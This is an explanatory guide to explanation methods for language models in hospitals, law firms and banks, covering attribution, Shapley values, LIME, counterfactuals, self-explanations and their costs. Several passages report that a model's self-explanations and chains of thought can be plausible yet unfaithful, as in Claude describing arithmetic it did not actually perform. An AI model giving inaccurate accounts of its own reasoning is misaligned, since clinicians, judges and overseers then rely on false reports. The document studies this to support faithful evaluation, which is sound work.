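# Choosing explanation methods for large language models in healthcare, law and other domains

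## What it means to explain a language model's output

An explanation of a language model's output is an account, meant for a person, of what led the model to produce that output. Hospitals, law firms, banks and public agencies use language models to sort letters, summarise files and recommend decisions, and eventually someone asks why a model produced a particular output. That person may be a clinician who has to act on the output, a judge, a regulator or someone affected by a decision. The recipient is whoever receives the explanation and has to use it. The organisation that has to supply it, the deployer, often did not build the model and may know little about how it works.

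### How a model arrives at an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes text generation as a loop. The model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this process several hundred times to produce a page.

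Language models can also classify text by predicting the next token. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, Jurafsky and Martin compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". A hospital can do the same with "urgent" and "routine". If "urgent" gets 0.80, that is the model's probability for the label, not the chance that the patient is seriously ill.

The loop leaves no record of reasons. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay the same for every letter the hospital feeds in, and no single weight has a meaning that a reader could look up. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

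A language model does not explain its reasoning just by communicating in ordinary language, as Herrera (2025) points out in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*. When asked for its reasons, the model generates more text by the same process, and that text now depends on the answer it has already given. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the network, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. They suspect that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

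### One letter, four kinds of explanation

Suppose a hospital receives a three-sentence referral letter. Sentence A reports chest pain on exertion. Sentence B reports that the patient's father had a heart attack early in life. Sentence C says the patient prefers morning appointments. The hospital's model marks the letter urgent with probability 0.80, and a cardiologist wants to know why.

One possible answer is an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Here A might get a high score, B a lower one and C a score near zero. The parts can be sentences, words or tokens, and there are several ways to compute the scores. One uses the Shapley value from game theory, calculated from the model's outputs when sentences are removed from the letter. Attributions show which parts of the letter the output came from, but not whether it was the pain or the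 exertion in sentence A that mattered.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led the model to a different output. For example, the model would have marked the letter routine if sentence A had described pain that occurs only when the patient presses on a rib. The cardiologist can check this by running the altered letter through the model. Unlike the scores, this explanation gives her a change that is enough to alter the model's output.

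Example-based explanations use other texts to explain an output. To explain why a model marked a letter urgent, a hospital might show three old letters from the training data that describe chest tightness on climbing stairs and that clinicians marked urgent. How much such letters explain depends on the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a classifier that assigns each new text to the class of the stored case it most resembles, so the case shown is part of the computation. With an ordinary language model, an old letter may only look similar to the new one, so someone has to show that training on it affected the output.

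The fourth kind is a natural-language explanation, which is written in ordinary words: "The letter is urgent because chest pain on exertion, in someone whose father had early heart disease, may point to narrowed coronary arteries." The letter doesn't mention coronary arteries. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that free-text explanations may bring in information from outside the input, which makes them easier to follow but harder to test. An explanation written by the model being explained is called a self-explanation. Reasoning text that the model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

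The form of an explanation does not show how it was produced. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from a product review whether the customer will buy. The model can supply a chain of thought, a list of the important words ("expensive", "high quality", "very useful") or a rewritten review meant to reverse the prediction. All three are self-explanations, which the model generates without anyone removing words to measure the change in probability or running the rewritten review. A deployer whose vendor offers "word importance" should ask whether it was measured by such tests or generated by the model.

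Surveys classify explanation methods differently. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, list attention, the weights with which a network links one token to another, as a separate class alongside attribution, examples and natural language. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, treat mechanistic interpretability, which inspects a model's internals, as a separate line of work from explaining single outputs. Mechanistic methods appear here only where they are used to check explanations from one of the four families, as with Claude's account of how it worked out its sum.

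### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction that most later work relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right (*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020).

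Two models could both mark the letter urgent with a probability of 0.80 and both give the sentence about coronary arteries as their explanation, which a cardiologist would readily accept. In the first model, deleting sentence A lowers the probability sharply and deleting sentence C has no effect. The second model was trained on old letters in which the form for urgent cases happened to ask about appointment times, so it learned to treat any mention of mornings as a sign of urgency. Deleting C lowers its probability to 0.30, while deleting A hardly changes it. The explanation is equally plausible in both cases, so the cardiologist cannot tell by reading it that it is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

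For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. If people could see how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. They also suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In the hospital example, the harm would come later, to a patient who has the same chest pain but whose doctor did not mention mornings. Agarwal and colleagues worry about clinical use in particular, where a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment. They add that demand for user-friendly products pushes developers towards plausibility.

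Deleting sentences exposed the second model, but it doesn't show the model's reasoning directly. As Sun stresses, there is no direct view of that reasoning to compare an explanation with, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that relies on assumptions. A letter with a sentence missing is odd, and the model may be reacting to the oddness. Jacovi and Goldberg sensibly suggest asking how faithful a method is, on which task and for which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful, because any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process and so departs from it somewhere. A method could be faithful enough for three-sentence referrals but useless for a forty-page case file.

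Herrera distinguishes truthfulness, or agreement with the facts and the source text, from these two properties. If the self-explanation puts the father's heart attack at age 45 and the letter gives no age, the explanation is untruthful. This fault is separate from misreporting what influenced the model, and a reader can catch it by checking the letter.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output on related inputs. Hase and Bansal tested it on people in two forms. In forward simulation a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation the person sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, and then predicts what the model will do with an altered version of that input. At the hospital one would show a nurse the letter, the mark and the explanation, strike out sentence C, and ask her whether the model still marks the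 letter urgent. Some of her answers will be right without any explanation, so the measure is a difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A nurse who trusted the coronary-artery sentence would mispredict the second model, because she would expect removing sentence C to change nothing. Unfaithful explanations tend to cause wrong predictions like this, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a judging model makes the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) separates the two more, presenting simulatability as a measure of usefulness rather than a test of what goes on inside the model.

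An experiment in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) suggests that an explanation can score well on simulatability, meaning that it helps predict a model's answers, while carrying rather little information about that model. The experiment used three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to the second question in a pair, with or without an explanation of the answer to the first. Chains of thought from the Llama model raised exact-match accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama's answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it was predicting those of the other two models. Most of the help therefore probably came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, and only about six points look specific to Llama.

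Smoother prose did not help either. Hong and Roth gained between 9.9 and 16.9 points by putting the most influential sentence into a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences"), but only between 1.7 and 2.4 when a language model rewrote the attributions as smoother prose. The language model was instructed to write one concise sentence and may have cut wording that the predictor needed, so fluency is not necessarily to blame, but it did not make up for the loss. Similarly, Hase and Bansal had found that students' ratings of how good an explanation was did not predict how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation, although with 32 students spread over ten conditions, the study could detect only large effects. Still, a deployer that chooses a method by asking staff which explanations they like is measuring only plausibility.

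### Explanation, documentation and justification

The explanations discussed so far each cover one output for one input, and Zhao and colleagues call them local explanations. People also use "explanation" for two other things.

Documentation describes the whole system, including its purpose, its training data, its accuracy and the cases it handles badly. The cardiologist might learn from it that the model misses one urgent letter in twenty, but not whether the letter on her desk is one of them. Attribution scores averaged over thousands of letters also describe the whole system. They show what the model relies on in general, but it can rely on something different in a particular letter.

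European law calls for both kinds of account. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A recital of the Act calls for instructions for use that help deployers understand how the system works and what its limits are. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian telecommunications regulator, summarizes Article 86 as giving a person badly affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Even extensive system documentation would not provide that explanation. An attribution alone might not either, because the decision includes whatever the staff did with the model's output.

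*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at its prediction, and a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses invented loan refusals to illustrate the difference. An attribution splits a risk score of 0.8 into a base of 0.4, plus 0.3 for recent defaults, plus 0.2 for low income, minus 0.1 for a stable job. A justification gives a reason why the refusal is right by citing a lending policy that rules out loans to anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%. An applicant could object to the attribution because the model weighed the wrong things, or to the justification because the rule is unfair or does not fit the case.

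In the hospital, the second imaginary model's decision is easy to justify, because chest pain on exertion with a family history deserves a prompt appointment, however the model used the word "morning". That justification is arguably enough for the patient, since what matters to her is whether the decision is right. It is not enough for whoever has to decide whether to keep using the model, because the model may have followed a rule that will fail on the next letter.

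Language models make justification and explanation unusually easy to confuse. Someone who asks "Why is this letter urgent?" wants a justification, and someone who asks "Why did you mark this letter urgent?" wants an explanation, but a model is likely to answer both with much the same paragraph about coronary arteries. The law does little to clarify the difference. Tajouri and colleagues observe that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, defines "explanation".

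## Deciding who needs the explanation and what it must answer

Before considering any method, a deployer should establish, in this order, who will receive the explanation, what that person will do with it, what question it must answer, which output it covers, and what access the deployer has to the model. A team that starts with its vendor's tool instead can easily end up with word scores that don't answer the recipient's question.

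### From the recipient to the question

The recipient of an explanation should be identified by role, rather than as an institution such as "the hospital", because different roles need different things. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) lists four groups of recipients. Developers need scores for individual tokens and traces of the model's internals so that they can find faults. Regulators and auditors need logs and justifications they can reproduce. Domain experts such as doctors need a clear rationale and some indication of how uncertain the model is. Patients and other end users need an explanation in lay terms. One output often has several recipients, in which case the deployer should go through the five steps once for each.

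The next step is to name the action the recipient will take using the explanation. "Understand the output" is too vague. The cardiologist will either accept the urgent mark or move the patient down the list. Her hospital's quality manager will decide whether to keep using the model. If nobody can name anything the recipient would do differently after reading the explanation, documentation of the whole system is probably enough.

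What the recipient will do with the explanation determines the question it must answer. The deployer should write that question as one sentence in the recipient's terms. A cardiologist who wants to check that the model based its urgent mark on symptoms asks, "Which parts of this letter made the model mark it urgent?" A patient whose letter the model marked routine might ask, "What would the letter have had to say for the model to mark it urgent?" If a question needs an "and", it is usually two questions and may need two methods.

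| The recipient's question | Family | Suits a recipient who will | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it rely on? | Attribution | check that the output rests on relevant parts of the input | what change to those parts would alter the output |
| What would have to be different? | Counterfactual explanations | contest a decision or apply again | what else in the input mattered |
| What does this resemble or come from? | Example-based explanations | compare the case with known ones, or trace an error to bad training texts | which features of the examples counted |
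| What reasoning led here? | Natural-language explanations | follow an argument and look for mistakes in it | whether the model followed that argument |

The third question needs care because a deployer can find similar cases in its own files but needs the training data to show where an output came from. The table omits two other common questions. Answering "Is the output right?" requires a justification, and answering "How often is it wrong?" requires documentation.

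### Choosing the output or the step to explain

A model that labels a referral letter takes one input and gives one label. An agent, which is a model that carries out a task in many steps and uses other software, produces a series of outputs. Suppose the hospital's agent reads the letter, searches the patient's record and books an appointment for three weeks later. The patient asks why she has to wait so long. The cause could be the model's judgement of urgency, a search that missed an earlier heart tracing, or a calendar with no free slots. A full calendar would be visible in the log, so it needs no explanation of the model. To find the cause, the deployer has to record the input and output of every step, then look for the step where a different output would have changed the booking.

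Explaining a step in the middle of a task usually means rerunning it with something removed, and vendors have begun to restrict this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announces that users of Claude Fable 5.2 can no longer edit the context around a block of the model's reasoning mid-conversation. The restriction is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that changes earlier messages and sends the old reasoning back fails with an error, unless the developer has the reasoning dropped. The model then loses its earlier reasoning as well as the deleted text, so a fair test needs a control run that drops the reasoning but keeps the text.

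### Listing the access the deployer has

Deployers of the leading commercial models do not see the full chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models return none by default. Several of these models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, so a deployer that wants a self-explanation should ask for the reasons for the output and check how often the request fails. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning with an optional summary, and Google Cloud's *Thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, warns that some requests return no summary even when the developer has turned summaries on. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and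 run, give the full text, but that its hosted models do not "for the time being". Vercel, which runs a gateway to many vendors' models, documents an option for summaries from hosted models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Token probabilities are also hard to get. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they are available only when the developer turns reasoning off, which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's list of baseline settings for Claude Fable 5.2 includes none for token probabilities. The programming library LangChain4j has such a setting for Google's models but demonstrates it with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a deployer using Gemini 4 should test whether the setting returns any probabilities.

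With the strongest models, then, the hospital could not simply read off the 0.80 that its model gave to "urgent". It would have to run the letter many times and count. Repeated runs are arguably the better measure anyway: once a model has reasoned its way to "urgent", the probability of that word as the next token is close to 1, whatever the chance that another run would have reasoned differently. Counting is noisy, however. If the true shares of urgent marks are p₁ for the full letter and p₂ for the letter with a sentence removed, and the hospital runs each version n times, the difference it measures has a standard error of

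√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

With ten runs of each version, a fall from 0.80 to 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.19, so the hospital will usually detect it. The hospital would need more than 550 runs of each version for a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 to reach two standard errors.

| Access | What it makes feasible | Rough cost of one explanation | Delay | Where a deployer finds it in late 2026 |
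|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Attribution by removing parts; counterfactuals checked by re-running; self-explanations; similar cases from the deployer's files | Removal: (parts + 1) × repeats; counterfactuals: several calls per candidate; self-explanation: one call; similar cases: a search | Seconds when calls run in parallel; longer for a counterfactual search, where each attempt depends on the last | Every commercial model |
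| Token probabilities | The same removal tests without repeats | Parts + 1 calls | Seconds | Some smaller or older GPT-6 models, with reasoning off |
| Weights | Attribution from gradients; inspection of internals; the full chain of thought | A few passes through the model for gradients | About as long as an answer | Open-weight models such as gpt-oss |
| Training data, usually with weights | Tracing an output to training texts | Grows with the amount of training text | Often too long for live use | Mostly texts the deployer used to adapt a model itself |

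These costs depend heavily on the length of the input. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic bills all reasoning as output, even if none of it is returned. If the letter and its instructions take 500 tokens and the model writes another 500, mostly reasoning, one call costs 2.4 cents. Testing each of the three sentences with ten repeats takes 40 calls and costs just under a dollar. A forty-page case file might have 1,000 sentences and 30,000 tokens, so the same test would take about 10,000 calls and cost about $2,600, before any discount for repeated input. Removing one page at a time would cost about $107, and the deployer could then test single sentences only on the pages that mattered. Exact Shapley values cost even more because they use every combination of parts.

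### What a survey of seven domains can settle

*Explainability in Practice*, a survey by Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025, since revised), describes how explanation needs differ across seven domains: medicine, finance, systematic reviews of research, customer relations, chatbots, social and behavioural science, and human resources. It does not cover law. Clinicians need explanations they can act on safely, while banks have to satisfy regulators and also face fraudsters who study explanations to game them. Hiring calls for evidence of fairness. The useful level of detail also varies. A moderator of hate speech wants to know which phrase triggered the label, while someone screening research papers is better served by a summary of the whole document.

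The survey's comparison also has a column of "preferred methods" for each domain, but deployers should be careful with it because it mostly records what published papers used. The column lists some form of attention display for five of the seven domains. Yet Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from several benchmarks that attention weights are the least reliable family of methods when people read them directly as explanations. They may be popular partly because the model computes them anyway. Papers on hiring and customer relations rarely test whether their explanations are faithful. Of the five works on human resources in the survey's tables, only one includes faithfulness among its measures, and it is itself a survey.

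The performance figures don't fill this gap. For example, RETAIN, a model with a built-in attention mechanism, predicts heart failure as well as a less transparent network does. That is a good reason to think transparency need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that the attention weights helped a clinician. Mohammadi and colleagues concede that most of their figures measure performance on the task and "indicate feasibility, not comparability".

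Their proposal for evaluation is more useful than the column of methods. It has two tiers, a technical core that every study should report and a validation layer that depends on the domain. The technical core has three measures. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the explanation, used as a simple model in its own right, gives the same output as the real model:

fidelity = (number of inputs on which the two outputs agree) / (number of inputs tested)

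*Faithfulness* is assessed by changing the input or the model's internals and observing the effect. For attributions, *completeness* requires the scores to account for the whole difference between the model's output on this input and its average output.

An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose we summarise the hospital's second model, which learned to treat any mention of mornings as urgent, with the rule "urgent if the letter reports chest pain on exertion". If the forms for urgent cases nearly always mention appointment times, the rule might match the model on 92 letters out of 100. Its fidelity would be 0.92, even though the model relies on mentions of mornings rather than chest pain.

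For the second tier, Mohammadi and colleagues prescribe review by expert clinicians in medicine, a regulatory audit in finance, a fairness audit in hiring, and user studies for chatbots and customer relations. A study would name the task and the recipients, report the technical measures, add the check for its domain, and publish its test materials. Separating the domain checks from the technical tests is sensible, because an explanation can pass the technical tests and still be useless on a hospital ward. The technical tests fit attribution best, though, because a single counterfactual has no scores to add up, and a written self-explanation does not give outputs for new letters until a person or another model interprets it.

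### Frameworks that choose by recipient, goal or legal category

The TAXAL framework from Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues starts from the recipient's role. The deployer then decides whether the need is cognitive (the recipient must understand), functional (the explanation must serve a task) or causal (the explanation must be faithful). Next, the deployer picks a matching method, weighs the trade-offs and tests the result in use. The framework's strength is that it lets the deployer plan for several recipients of one system. In a hypothetical law firm, staff who review contracts get a counterfactual showing why the model flagged a clause, and clients can ask for a simplified summary of the risk.

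TAXAL is weaker at matching methods to needs. Its guide assigns attribution to functional needs, but one of its tables lists SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution tools, under causal needs. Another table rates six techniques high, medium or low on each dimension, but gives no low ratings. It rates chain of thought medium for causal faithfulness, although Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues elsewhere describe its causal tracing as weak. They call the ratings illustrative, and deployers should not treat them as test results.

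Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, combine a legal and a goal-based way to choose the properties an explanation needs. For the legal route, they sort the AI Act's eight high-risk areas into four kinds of impact: safety, surveillance, access to rights or resources, and influence on behaviour. For the goal-based route, they give each role a main goal. A deployer checks decisions against its own expertise, the subject of a decision wants to know how to change it, an auditor checks compliance, and a provider improves the model. Each impact and goal calls for some of six properties: faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, intuitiveness, verifiability against expert knowledge, actionability and scalability. Faithfulness is always among them. The legal route can be used to identify which properties matter most, but it cannot show that the law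 demands a particular method. Krutský and colleagues note that lawyers dispute whether the Act requires technical explanation methods at all.

Krutský and colleagues give the example of a school considering software that detects cheating from a camera feed. Because the software is used for surveillance, its explanations should be intuitive. They should also be robust and verifiable, because the school wants to check the software against its own experience. Even with faithfulness added, these properties are not enough to choose a method. If the software is a single image-recognition network, the researchers suggest maps that highlight parts of the picture, which are a form of attribution. If the school can still choose the model, they suggest one that first extracts facial features and then classifies them, which makes counterfactuals about those features possible. The recommendation depends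 on the school's control over the model, since the recipient and the goal are the same in both cases.

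## Finding which parts of the input mattered with attribution

To compute an attribution for the referral letter, the hospital picks the output it wants to explain and divides the letter into parts. It then runs the model on versions of the letter with some parts missing or altered, and uses the changes in output to score each part. Every step involves a choice that can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a ranking should publish the assumptions with it.

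### Choosing what to score and what to remove

An attribution explains a number. For a label such as "urgent", the number is the label's probability or the share of repeated runs that end in it. Free text must first be converted into a number. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has the user write a rule, such as "the answer contains 'no'", and counts how often it holds. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) measures how similar in meaning each new answer is to the original. Similarity is riskier when a decision is at stake, because an answer that changes only "urgent" to "not urgent" may still count as very similar.

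The next choice is how large the parts should be. Single words are a poor default for long texts because there are many of them and few mean much alone. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show a programming request in which word-level scores are spread thinly over dozens of fragments. When they group the words into larger parts (the task, a rule about capital letters and a definition of vowels), a developer can see which requirement had little effect.

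Boyle and colleagues let users choose how to divide the input into parts for scoring. In their example, GPT-4o-mini declines to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Sentence-level scores identified the two relevant sentences. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" and could see that the model had used the lack of other dishes. The fidelity score, which measures how fast the output changes as the top-ranked parts are removed, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

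In a user study, ten people made explanations with the tool, and four machine-learning experts compared these with the output of two automatic methods. The experts found the hand-made version most helpful in 64% of comparisons. The study was small and measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. Users can also keep redrawing boundaries until the result agrees with what they already believed, which is why the tool displays the fidelity score. People without machine-learning experience rated its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, so a hospital should probably have a specialist set the units once for each type of document.

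The last choice is how to define "missing". Deleting a sentence is simplest, but one can also replace it with a neutral sentence or average over many plausible replacements. Sarpong and Commey point out that such definitions generally give different scores when the parts of the input depend on one another, as sentences in a letter do. If the hospital replaces "prefers morning appointments" with "prefers afternoon appointments", it tests whether the word "morning" matters, whereas deleting the phrase tests whether any mention of appointments does.

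### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Take the three-sentence letter again: A reports chest pain on exertion, B the father's early heart attack, and C a preference for morning appointments. Here is the probability of "urgent" for every possible version:

| Sentences in the letter | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.30 |
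| B and C | 0.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

Leave-one-out removes one part at a time from the full letter. If v(S) is the probability for a letter containing only the sentences in S, and N is the set of all the sentences, then

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Sentence A scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, B scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and C scores 0. The scores add up to 1.10, although the whole letter raised the probability by only 0.70.

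The excess comes from an interaction between A and B. A alone adds 0.20 to the empty letter's probability and B alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70. The remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present, because exertional pain is more alarming in someone with a family history. Removing either sentence eliminates that 0.40, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, counts an effect shared by several sentences only once. To calculate it, we add the letter's sentences one at a time and record how much each changes the model's output. A sentence's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

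| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

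where the sum runs over every set S of parts that does not include i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. Naudot and colleagues list three guarantees that matter here. The values add up to the total change in output (efficiency), parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal values (symmetry), and a part that never changes the output gets zero (the null-player property).

Neither method is better in every case. Leave-one-out shows how the model's output would change if a sentence were removed from the letter, which the cardiologist could check directly. It fails when two parts of the letter give the same information. If a letter mentioned exertional pain twice, and either mention alone was enough to raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, removing one would change nothing and both would score zero. The Shapley value would give each 0.35. But Shapley values don't show how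 parts interact. Someone who sees 0.40 for A might expect a letter with only sentence A to reach 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, when it actually reaches 0.30. For a short letter, the hospital can just report that A and B had their effect together.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single input. The hospital generates versions of the letter with random sentences missing, runs the model on each, and finds the coefficients β that minimise

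Σₖ wₖ [ v(Sₖ) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢ zₖᵢ ]²

Here zₖᵢ is 1 if version k contains sentence i and 0 otherwise, and the weight wₖ is larger for versions closer to the original. The coefficient βᵢ is sentence i's score. LIME usually also limits the number of non-zero coefficients.

The scores depend on how the versions of the letter are weighted. With all eight versions weighted equally, A scores 0.40 and B 0.30, the same as their Shapley values. If each missing sentence halves a version's weight, A scores about 0.47 and B about 0.37. As the weight concentrates on the nearly complete letters, the scores approach the leave-one-out figures of 0.60 and 0.50. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) derives the weights for which this kind of regression recovers Shapley values in general, and calls the method Kernel SHAP.

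Integrated Gradients needs to see inside the network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of the numbers that represent the input changes slightly. The method moves gradually from a baseline x′ that carries no information, often all zeros, to the real input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Suppose each sentence has a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with a and b as the values for sentences A and B. The function 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.40ab reproduces all eight probabilities in the table. Its gradient for a is 0.20 + 0.40b. If all the values rise together from 0 to 1, b averages one half, so A scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. B scores 0.30 in the same way. In a real model, the values that change are the numbers that encode each token, and the halfway points don't correspond to any actual text.

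In principle, these scores too add up to the change in output from the baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%, and that how to choose the baseline is still an open question. The 5% figure may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. On one such model, Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used 200 steps and found that the scores missed the true change by a median of 47%. The error fell to 17% when he kept the choice of sub-networks fixed along the path. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are also mixtures of experts, so a deployer using them should check that the scores add up to the change in output. Even when they don't, the ranking may still be useful. In Nguyen's tests, deleting tokens in ranked order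 beat deleting them in random order on 91% of targets.

| Method | Access | Work for n parts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Text only, with repeated runs; token probabilities remove the need for repeats | n + 1 versions |
| LIME | As for leave-one-out | As many versions as the deployer samples |
| Shapley values | As for leave-one-out | 2ⁿ versions for exact values |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | Often 20 to 300 gradient passes, whatever n is |

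### What sampling and grouping save

Computing exact Shapley values takes 8 calls for three sentences and 1,048,576 for twenty. At 2.4 cents a call, as in the earlier cost example, twenty sentences would cost about $25,000 before any repeats.

One solution is to average over a random sample of orders, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes. Each order of twenty sentences takes 19 new calls, so a hundred orders take about 1,900. Regression on sampled combinations usually gives better estimates for the same number of calls, and it can work with very few calls when only a handful of parts matter. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) explained a model's answer about Antarctic weather using 32 altered versions of the 98-sentence source text. They fitted a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero.

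As with the pages of the case file, the hospital can start with larger parts. If the twenty sentences form four paragraphs of five, it needs 16 calls to score the paragraphs and another 32 to score the sentences in the top one. But Boyle and colleagues note that an important sentence in a lower-ranked paragraph never gets its own score.

Naudot and colleagues test another shortcut, a sliding window that computes Shapley values only among neighbouring parts and leaves the rest of the text in place. The number of model calls then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the values need not add up to the total, and equal parts can get unequal scores. On the referral letter, a window of two sentences gives A and B 0.40 each. The difference between them disappears because B, in the middle, falls into two windows and A into only one.

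A deployer can also pay for only one call to the expensive model. In *RoPE-LIME* by Picov and Goru (2026), GPT-4o-mini writes the answer, and a much smaller open model, Qwen-8B, computes how probable that answer is under each altered input. On questions with nine to eleven candidate sentences, the method identified the sentences people had marked as relevant better than leave-one-out did, with an F1 score (a balance of hits and false alarms) of 0.46 against 0.27. However, Picov and Goru chose the best sampling settings on the same questions. More importantly, people marked the sentences that support the answer, which may not be the ones GPT-4o-mini used. The scores measure how the input affects the probability Qwen-8B gives the answer, so a hospital that presented them as an explanation of GPT-4o-mini would be guessing that both models rely on the same sentences.

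### When the same input gives different outputs

Shapley's guarantees depend on a given combination always having the same value, but a language model that samples its output can give it different values. In the Shapley sum, the probability for "A alone" is added when A joins the empty letter and subtracted when B joins A. If the hospital runs the model again each time, the two figures differ by chance and do not cancel. Naudot and colleagues prove that efficiency, the guarantee that the scores add up to the change in output, then no longer holds in general.

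They propose storing the result for each combination and reusing it. This restores the guarantees and cuts the work for three sentences from 24 evaluations to 8. They warn that it may also make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but it restores efficiency only if the averages are also stored and reused.

Stored scores are still noisy. Suppose the hospital runs each of the eight versions ten times and keeps the shares of "urgent". The score for C, which should be zero, then has a standard error of about 0.09. The null-player guarantee does not ensure a score of zero here, because it applies only if the measured shares with and without C are exactly equal. The difference between A and B is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.14, so B would score at least as high as A in more than a quarter of attempts. For the difference to be twice its standard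 error, the hospital would need 74 runs of each version, or 592 calls, which cost about $14. For most purposes the hospital would do better to report that A and B both mattered and that their order is uncertain.

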